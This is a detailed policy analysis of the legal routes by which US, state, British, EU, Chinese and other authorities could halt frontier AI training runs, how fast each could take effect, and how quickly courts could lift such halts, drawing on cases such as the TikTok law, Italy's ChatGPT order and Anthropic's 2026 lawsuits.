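In May 2022 the leaders of both parties in the Senate wanted to pass a $40 billion aid package for Ukraine immediately, but Senator Rand Paul refused consent. The Senate passed it a week later by 86 votes to 11. A week's delay would matter in the last days of a training run, but 41 senators could block a bill to halt training altogether.

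Congress may also be away. In 2026 the House planned to leave Washington after the week of 14 September and return after the November elections, WLRN reported. Leaders can recall members if they agree there is an emergency, but travel takes at least a day. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

Once Congress passes a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supported a halt, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Getting those votes is possible after a disaster but would be hard on the basis of an evaluation report.

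### State laws and urgency clauses

California's SB 53, the obvious comparison, was introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener on 7 January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it 265 days later, and it took effect 94 days after that. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Hochul didn't sign it until December, after negotiating changes. Developers don't have to comply until January 2027, more than a year after she signed.

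A gap between passing a law and requiring compliance would defeat the purpose of a halt, as would a late compliance date in an agency rule. It also gives opponents time to reopen the debate. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 37 days in 2024 but gave companies until February 2026 to comply, and in August 2025 legislators postponed that deadline.

A federal statute takes effect when the president signs it unless the text sets another date. In many states, new laws take effect after a delay by default, and the legislature needs a special vote or clause to make one effective at once.

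- **California.** An ordinary law usually takes effect on 1 January of the following year. An urgency statute takes effect immediately, but it needs two-thirds of each house and a written explanation of why it is urgent. It can't create a new office, so a halt passed this way would have to rely on an existing agency.
- **Texas.** A law can take effect at once with two-thirds of each house. Otherwise it takes effect 90 days after the session ends. The legislature normally meets for only 140 days every second year, so the governor may first have to call a special session.
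- **Illinois.** A bill that passes after 31 May can't take effect before the following June unless three-fifths of each house agree.

New York has no such supermajority rule. Its constitution requires legislators to wait three days before voting on a bill, but the governor can waive the wait with a "message of necessity". Governor Andrew Cuomo issued one in January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook school shooting. The state Senate passed a gun-control law on the night of 14 January, and the Assembly passed it the next day. Cuomo signed it that afternoon, and its ban on selling guns the law newly classified as assault weapons took effect immediately.

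That law is perhaps the best state precedent for a halt, because it immediately stopped companies from doing something that had been legal the day before. But drafting it so quickly led to a legal flaw. At the end of 2013 a federal judge upheld most of the law but struck down a rule that limited owners to loading seven rounds in a ten-round magazine, calling the number arbitrary. A legislator who picked a computing threshold overnight could face the same criticism.

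A state halt would also depend on Congress not overriding it. Lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether a federal AI law should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The bills that would pause training or construction

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the bill closest to a direct halt. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

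It would also pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of any AI system whose training takes at least 10^25 computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so the pause would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. Because the pause would cover fine-tuning as well as training, a developer couldn't avoid it by calling a run an update to an old model.

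Under this bill, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. That could take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later without a permanent director. Delay in setting up the department would extend the pause, so an administration that disliked the pause would have a reason to hurry.

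Under the bill to ban artificial superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar, some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, though several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

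By 6 November, the House version had 12 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and neither version had received a hearing or a vote, according to Heffernan's fiercely critical commentary *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026).

Sanders's other bill has more support but would not stop a training run. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. The bill would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law, but a developer could keep training in the data centres it already had.

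The moratorium would still limit future runs, because a developer couldn't add chips to an existing site if a court counted that as "upgrading". It would also be hard to lift. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the gains with workers and protected communities near data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

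In March most lawmakers of both parties rejected a moratorium on AI data centers, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand the lead in AI to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Both versions of the bill were still in committee at the end of August. The politics then changed quickly, mostly because of electricity prices. After Republicans lost heavily in November, Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to back a moratorium before they gave up their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

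On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to pass, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One of them was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the floor. If he becomes the committee's chairman in January, as is customary, a vote will be easier to arrange, but that won't ensure the bill passes.

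All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The same applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". AP reported that in early December there was no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain, even though 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

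Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new campaign to halt frontier development, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. That is a reasonable argument, but Congress would first have to pass the pause itself, which could also be slow.

Congress might pass a short halt on training more quickly by adding it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In November lawmakers were trying to use the bill to limit chip exports, weeks after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The leaders of both parties in the House supported the idea, according to Lau and colleagues. A halt would need similar support from the leadership.

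### Why a statute is hard to overturn

A clear statute would remove the main objection to a halt ordered by an agency or a president, which is that Congress never authorised it. Congress also doesn't have to take public comment or prove to a judge that its reasons were the best available. A developer challenging the law would mainly have to argue that it was unconstitutional.

An AI company could argue that the halt took its property without compensation, since its expensive chips would sit idle. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it studied the environmental damage. The Court held that a temporary moratorium isn't automatically a taking and that judges should weigh the circumstances of each case. A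 pause on training while officials wrote safety rules would be much like the Tahoe moratorium.

A law that named one company would be legally riskier because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. Congress could reduce that risk by halting everyone's training above a set computing threshold, which would also stop the company's rivals from using the pause to overtake it.

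A free speech claim is harder to predict, but the TikTok case gives some guidance. The law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. ByteDance and TikTok sued in May 2024, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted Congress's aim of keeping data on 170 million American users away from China, an aim unrelated to what those users said. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, but a halt based on computing power would probably get similar treatment, provided Congress had good evidence of the danger.

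Statutes are also durable because they take work to repeal. Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on approving data centre projects shortly before the November election, lost, and lifted the pause by the end of the month (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). If the pause had been a statute, Abbott would have needed the legislature to repeal it. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a new moratorium until the legislature could pass lasting protections.

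### The TikTok law went unenforced for a year

The government did not enforce the TikTok law even after the Supreme Court upheld it. The app stopped working for American users late on 18 January 2025 and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended that order four times. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. A group of mostly American investors took over the US business on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline.

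Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, so nobody else could easily take the matter to court. Judges rarely order the government to prosecute someone. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that two states couldn't sue to make federal officials arrest more immigrants.

The law had some effect even without enforcement. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, more than three weeks after Trump's order, because the penalty was up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for 170 million users. A president's promise not to sue doesn't cancel penalties owed under a statute, and a later administration might have tried to collect them. The companies restored the app only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no liability.

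A president who opposed a halt on AI training could treat it the same way, and could also pardon executives who broke it. A cautious developer might still obey because of the risk of prosecution under a later president, but one that believed it was weeks from a decisive lead might accept that risk, particularly if it had a letter from the attorney general.

Congress could make a halt harder to leave unenforced by letting state attorneys general sue developers that broke it. It could also penalise cloud companies that supply those developers with computing power, as it penalised app stores in the TikTok law. Cloud companies have many other customers and less to gain than developers from any one training run, so they would have more reason to comply.

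## How quickly could governments outside the United States act?

Several foreign governments could act at least as fast as Washington did in June. British ministers can make emergency law within hours. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority sent DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a list of questions and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

For most governments outside the United States, jurisdiction is a harder problem than speed, because most frontier training takes place in the United States and most of the rest in China. A British or European order could block local access to a model within days, but it could stop the training only if the developer depended on people, chips or data in that territory.

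| Instrument | Likely time to bind once officials decide | Review |
|---|---|---|
| UK emergency regulations | Hours | Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them; courts can strike them down |
| EU order restricting a general-purpose model | Days in an emergency, probably months otherwise | EU General Court |
| European data-protection order | A day or two | National courts |
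| Chinese suspension order | Unknown, possibly hours | Courts in theory, but companies rarely sue |

### British emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary law without asking Parliament first. Normally the King makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone, so how soon the regulations become binding depends mostly on how quickly lawyers can write them.

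The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can prohibit a specified activity, confiscate property and create offences that carry up to three months in prison. A short regulation could therefore ban training runs above a computing threshold throughout the UK.

The minister has to be satisfied of three things:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
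2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or limit some part of it, because existing law might be too slow or too weak.
3. The need is urgent.

An emergency means an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and the loss of services such as energy, communications and health care. The 2004 Act also requires the minister to declare that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights.

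AI agents attacking British hospitals or the power grid would clearly meet this test. A half-trained model with alarming safety evaluation results is a harder case. The Act covers a "situation" that "threatens" damage, and the threat can begin abroad, so a minister could argue that a dangerous model with weak containment is already an emergency. The argument would be much stronger with a written assessment from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Without one, the developer could reply that no harm was imminent.

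A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them, according to the legislation website's *Part 2 Emergency powers*. If Parliament is on a long break, it has to return within five days. Approved regulations still lapse 30 days after the minister made them, but the minister can then make new ones. A halt could therefore last for months if both Houses kept agreeing to it.

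A developer could challenge the regulations in court from the first day. British judges can strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights or exceed the powers in the 2004 Act, though they can't strike down an Act of Parliament.

No UK government appears to have used the emergency powers in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute, which Parliament passed in six days in March 2020. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes these powers as a last resort for the most serious emergencies. Political reluctance would probably delay an AI halt more than legal procedure would.

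A British ban would matter most for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The ban could cover engineers in London who ran a training job on chips in another country. But Google could transfer the job to its staff in California, much as an American developer could respond to an export letter by replacing its foreign staff with Americans.

### The British argument over a kill switch

In 2026 some members of Parliament tried to create a power designed for AI. They used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced in November 2025 to update security rules for essential services.

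Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12, an amendment that Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* described as a way to close data centres during a large-scale AI emergency. It had 11 other sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent. The text is in the UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

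The clause would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- somebody or something had compromised an important computer system;
- an AI system in use in a data centre had caused or contributed to this;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

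The AI system had to be available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. A model still in training would usually not meet that condition, and it might not have compromised anything yet. But if a released model caused the emergency, the Secretary of State could have closed the whole data centre, which would also have stopped any training there.

The clause's preparations for a shutdown were probably its most useful part, because they would have shortened the compliance stage, which most emergency laws make no provision for. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. Before restarting, they would also have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another one.

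The Secretary of State would have had to explain a direction to Parliament within seven days of giving it and to seek a debate, but neither House would have had to approve it. If officials entered a site or turned systems off themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or order compensation. The clause set no deadline for the court.

MPs debated new clause 12 with many other amendments on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one speaker cited the loss of access to Fable 5 as a warning about British dependence on decisions made in Washington. The bill passed the Commons without the clause. MPs voted down a proposed register of hostile states by 258 to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's account of the bill's remaining stages.

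Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in early September. He called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Industry reaction was mixed. One common complaint, reflected in the title of ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, was that British firms would still rely heavily on foreign technology.

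The British government rejected the kill switch within days. Its main argument was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on a kill switch to prevent a global disaster. It is less convincing when a model is running British hospital or energy systems, because disconnecting it from those systems could limit the damage even if it kept running abroad.

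Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. Unlike his amendment, it would ban development as well as use. The ban would apply to AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the human authorities responsible for it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Officials would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that developers could use to build such a system. That could plausibly cover a large training run. But few private members' bills become law without government support, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support this one.

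### What British ministers proposed instead

Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that UK ministers were considering new powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

On 12 October, UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised changes to the cyber bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including better reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

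A government amendment followed a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, but detailed regulations and consultation with industry would come later. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. On this reading, ministers could inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refused, and an American developer could fall within the law as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company used its model.

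Neither account describes a power to stop training. If Smith is right about the amendment's reach, its main benefit would be to let British officials demand test results from a developer in San Francisco instead of waiting for the developer to volunteer them.

That evidence currently depends in part on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies' access to frontier models, and that the AI Security Institute had only recently resumed testing them. The US government could therefore delay a British finding of danger, which would also delay any British order.

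The original bill does contain one power that could interrupt a training run. The technology secretary could direct regulated organisations to take specific, proportionate measures against cyber threats to national security, such as separating a high-risk network from other systems. These organisations would include medium and large data centres, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). A minister might use this power to isolate a training cluster if AI agents running on it were attacking outside systems. Such a direction would be harder to justify if a model had only produced worrying test results.

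The government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that the existing rules the bill amends cover only essential services and some digital services. An AI developer that rents computing power from another company might therefore not be subject to a direction, though that company could be.

### From an alert to an order under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's new enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models give it a fairly clear path from a danger signal to a restriction:

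1. **Alert.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a reasoned "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
2. **Information request.** The Commission can demand documents and answers, and it sets the deadline in each request.
3. **Evaluation.** After consulting a board of national representatives, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or to the source code.
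4. **Order.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls the last step a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets no overall deadline. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a formal measure. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. It can also begin an evaluation without first requesting information, and the Act doesn't clearly require it to do an evaluation before imposing a restriction.

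The Commission could probably issue an order within days if it already had strong evidence. If it followed every step, it would probably need several months, because it would have to wait for documents, arrange access, run tests and hear the developer's response. The deadlines for incident reports in the EU's voluntary code of practice could help the Commission learn of an incident sooner, but they don't limit how long it takes to decide.

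A case under another law gives some idea of how quickly the Commission can act. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users to watch videos. On 17 April the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to demand a risk assessment within 24 hours. On 22 April it threatened to suspend the reward scheme, and two days later TikTok suspended the scheme voluntarily. On 5 August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the scheme legally binding.

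TikTok stopped seven days after the first formal demand, and the binding decision came 110 days after that demand. But the Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission order interim measures, and the AI Act has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models. A threat under the AI Act might therefore be less effective.

The restriction power covers models on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and development before a model's release. But developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 computing operations, so officials may know about a large training run before it ends.

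By early October 2026 the Commission had apparently not restricted any model under these powers. It could try to obtain a pause in training by threatening to exclude models from the market, as Washington could with export controls. But some developers already accept delays in Europe. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

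National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, the products that companies build from models. An authority that finds a risky system gives its operator at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the operator doesn't comply, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. In most cases, other governments and the Commission then have up to three months to object. This power could remove a dangerous product from sale, but the developer could keep training the underlying model.

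### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European data-protection authorities can act faster. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data, and one authority has used this power against a leading AI developer.

On 20 March 2023 a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It cited the leak and OpenAI's lack of age checks and of a legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, which required the full board to confirm it within 30 days.

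OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once. In April the Garante published a list of changes it wanted, including clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

OpenAI negotiated instead of asking a court to suspend the order. It later went to court over a €15 million fine, which the Garante announced in December 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly cancelled it a year later. Even if OpenAI had a good case against the original order, a final judgment that took as long would have come far too late to help.

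The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek. It sent the company questions on 28 January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found that answer wholly inadequate and issued an immediate order on 30 January. No court seems to have ruled on the order. DeepSeek had no Italian office for officials to visit, so it could ignore an order more easily than OpenAI could.

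Italy would now find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. It has since set up a company in Ireland, which makes the Irish authority its main supervisor. Another country's authority can still act alone in an urgent case, but its measure can last no more than three months and applies only in that country.

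### Privacy orders that reached training

Both Italian orders mainly affected people's access to a chatbot. Two authorities have come closer to stopping training.

In 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. The change took effect on 26 June. On 2 July Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using personal data this way immediately, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. The authority lifted the order on 30 August, 59 days later, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly what it was doing and make it easier for them to object.

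In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the country's High Court to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts. Within days, on 8 August, X promised the court that it would suspend the practice, and in September it made the promise permanent. X had been using the posts since May, about three months before the authority went to court.

These cases show that a regulator can use an ordinary privacy law to legally restrict a developer's training within days. But they concerned particular data, so Meta and X could remove the disputed posts and continue training on everything else. A privacy authority also has to identify unlawful use of personal data, which may be unrelated to what makes a model dangerous.

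European authorities have a stronger remedy, which is to order a developer to erase a model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, advised that they could do this in some cases if the developer had trained the model on unlawfully processed data. An authority would need solid evidence about the data, and the developer would almost certainly challenge the order.

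### Chinese suspension powers

China is the only other country with several developers near the frontier, so its government could stop training runs that Western governments have no legal power to stop. Its published rules on AI deal mainly with services to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a provider to correct violations and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they give regulators no clear power over a model still in development.

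More general laws fill some of that gap. China's Emergency Response Law lets governments close premises, restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that could make an emergency worse. Officials could probably use these powers on a data centre. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council approves. Those restrictions could isolate a model but might not stop a training run inside one building.

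A developer can't tell from either law how quickly an order might come. One of the better-documented examples is the action against Didi, a ride-hailing company that listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a security review and ordered Didi to stop registering new users. On 4 July it told app stores to remove the Didi app. Didi couldn't register new users again until January 2023, about 18 months after the first order.

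Chinese regulators may not need a formal order to halt training. They often summon company executives for a private talk, after which the company changes course. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A similar instruction could stop a training run within hours, and the public might never hear of it.

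Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the agency's order normally stays in force during the lawsuit. The Data Security Law makes the result of a national data-security review final. Didi accepted a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) instead of going to court, and no AI developer is known to have sued over a suspension.

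## How soon could a court lift a halt, and how does that change the comparison?

A federal judge could lift a halt within a day or two, though two or three weeks is more likely if both sides file evidence. An appeals court could then restore the halt, and some halts would survive the whole case.

Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits over its exclusion from government work are the best recent guide to how soon a court could lift a halt. A California judge blocked a presidential directive against the company after 27 days, while a court in Washington upheld a closely related order. The time to reversal can change which legal route looks best. Over three months, an order that takes effect quickly but is easier to block could halt training for about as many days as a statute that takes longer to pass but is harder to overturn. Over a year, the statute would halt training for many more days, if Congress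 passed it.

### Where a developer would sue

A developer would usually sue in a federal district court, where one judge decides. A company suing a federal agency can generally file where the company is headquartered, where the agency is, or where the main events took place. A San Francisco developer could therefore file in California or Washington, DC, and perhaps in Texas if the idle data centre was there.

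Some statutes, such as those on FAA orders and OSHA standards, remove that choice by sending challenges straight to a court of appeals. Three judges then decide the case, mostly from the agency's written record. The developer therefore has only one court to persuade before the Supreme Court. In March the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two supply-chain statutes that required challenges in different courts, so the company filed two cases.

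If a state court ordered the halt, the developer would normally have to appeal within that state's courts, because federal trial judges can't review state court decisions.

### How soon a judge could act

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order (TRO). On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against the law firm WilmerHale. The firm sued the next day, and that evening a judge blocked the order's restrictions on government contracts and access to federal buildings. So a court can suspend part of a president's order against a named organisation about a day after it is signed.

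A judge may also decline to move that fast. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Anthropic asked for a TRO when it sued on 9 March. After a conference the next day, Judge Rita Lin treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction, to give the government time to respond and let both sides submit more evidence. She held a hearing on 24 March and granted the injunction two days later, 17 days after Anthropic filed.

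Anthropic sued ten days after the directive. A developer with a training run at stake would probably file within a day or two and could have a preliminary injunction about three weeks after the halt.

A judge can also suspend an agency's action under section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, as Lin did in March alongside an injunction. A suspension postpones the action's effective date, while an injunction bars officials from enforcing it.

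A developer would probably find a temporary restraining order harder to get than WilmerHale did. The developer would argue that preserving the status quo means letting the run continue, and the government would argue that it means keeping training paused at the saved checkpoint. A judge who had just read an alarming evaluation report might well leave the halt in place for two weeks and schedule a prompt hearing.

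### How an appeal could restore the halt

The government can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. It usually can't appeal a TRO, but there are exceptions. In April 2025 the Supreme Court treated a TRO about teacher-training grants as a preliminary injunction and suspended it 25 days after the trial judge issued it.

The government would go through the courts in order:

1. It asks the trial judge to delay her own ruling. Lin delayed the March injunction for seven days, and Anthropic didn't object.
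2. It asks the court of appeals for a stay. The court can grant an "administrative" stay within hours, which holds everything in place while the judges read the arguments.
3. It makes an emergency application to the Supreme Court, which in 2025 granted most of the Trump administration's requests to suspend lower-court orders.

Higher courts suspended the rulings against the steel seizure and the emergency tariffs within a day.

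If the trial judge delays the effect of her ruling lifting the halt, the developer may not be able to restart training before a higher court takes over. If she doesn't, the developer might have a few hours or days to train. A run that was nearly finished when the halt began could finish in that time, and a later stay couldn't undo the training.

### Relief for the companies that sued

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited how far an injunction against the government can reach. Several judges had blocked Trump's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The Court held, six to three, that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts. A judge can give each plaintiff complete relief but shouldn't extend the injunction to people who haven't sued.

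The ruling makes almost no difference to an order that halts one company, because that company would be the plaintiff. If the president halted the whole industry, an injunction would free only the developers that sued. The others would stay idle while a rival trained, so they would probably sue within days.

They could also sue together as a class. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the same citizenship order for a nationwide class of children. The Supreme Court also left open whether a judge can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. *CASA* may therefore do little to protect an agency rule. It would do more to protect a presidential order or a statute, because a court can't set aside either one under that Act.

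An injunction also binds only the officials the developer has sued and those acting with them. Lin's injunction covered 17 agencies but not the Executive Office of the President, because Anthropic had no evidence that the office had acted to carry out the directive. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also left every agency free to take any lawful action it could have taken before the directive. A government that lost a case over a halt could try again under a different statute.

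### Anthropic's win in California

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, Trump posted on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

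These measures restricted what the government and its contractors could buy. They didn't affect Anthropic's right to train models, so the case is only partly comparable to a halt.

Lin blocked all three measures on 26 March, mainly on the ground of retaliation for speech. A company that claims retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

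Much of the evidence against the government came from its own officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote that memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that the designation probably violated the statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems. The wrong official had provided the risk assessment, and the Pentagon hadn't explained why milder measures wouldn't work. Anthropic also hadn't received notice or a chance to respond.

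Lin found irreparable harm based on the constitutional violations and Anthropic's business losses, including three collapsed deals worth more than $180 million. The financial losses counted because the government didn't dispute that they were unrecoverable.

Lin could weigh the harms more easily than a judge could in a case about training. Her injunction let the Pentagon stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, so she could protect the company without making the military accept the risk it complained about. An injunction against a halt would let the developer resume the training the government considered dangerous.

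The government filed its appeal on 2 April, the day the seven-day delay ended, but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled. One likely reason the government didn't hurry is that the injunction barely constrained it. In late July a government lawyer said the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and meant to finish by 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. If the government lost a case about a dangerous training run, it would almost certainly ask for a stay the same day.

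Lin made her decision final on 27 August, 181 days after the directive. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already running on military systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This time Lin refused to delay her ruling, because the government had obeyed the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

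Anthropic did lose one argument that matters for a halt, its claim that the president had no authority to give the directive. Lin rejected this because the company had cited a few procurement laws only in passing and hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A developer contesting a halt should find the argument easier to make, because a president has much more control over what federal agencies buy than over what a private company does in its own data centre.

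### Anthropic's loss in Washington

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged this designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, 206 days after Hegseth made it.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged actions | Presidential directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | Designation under the 2018 supply-chain act |
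| Who can pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
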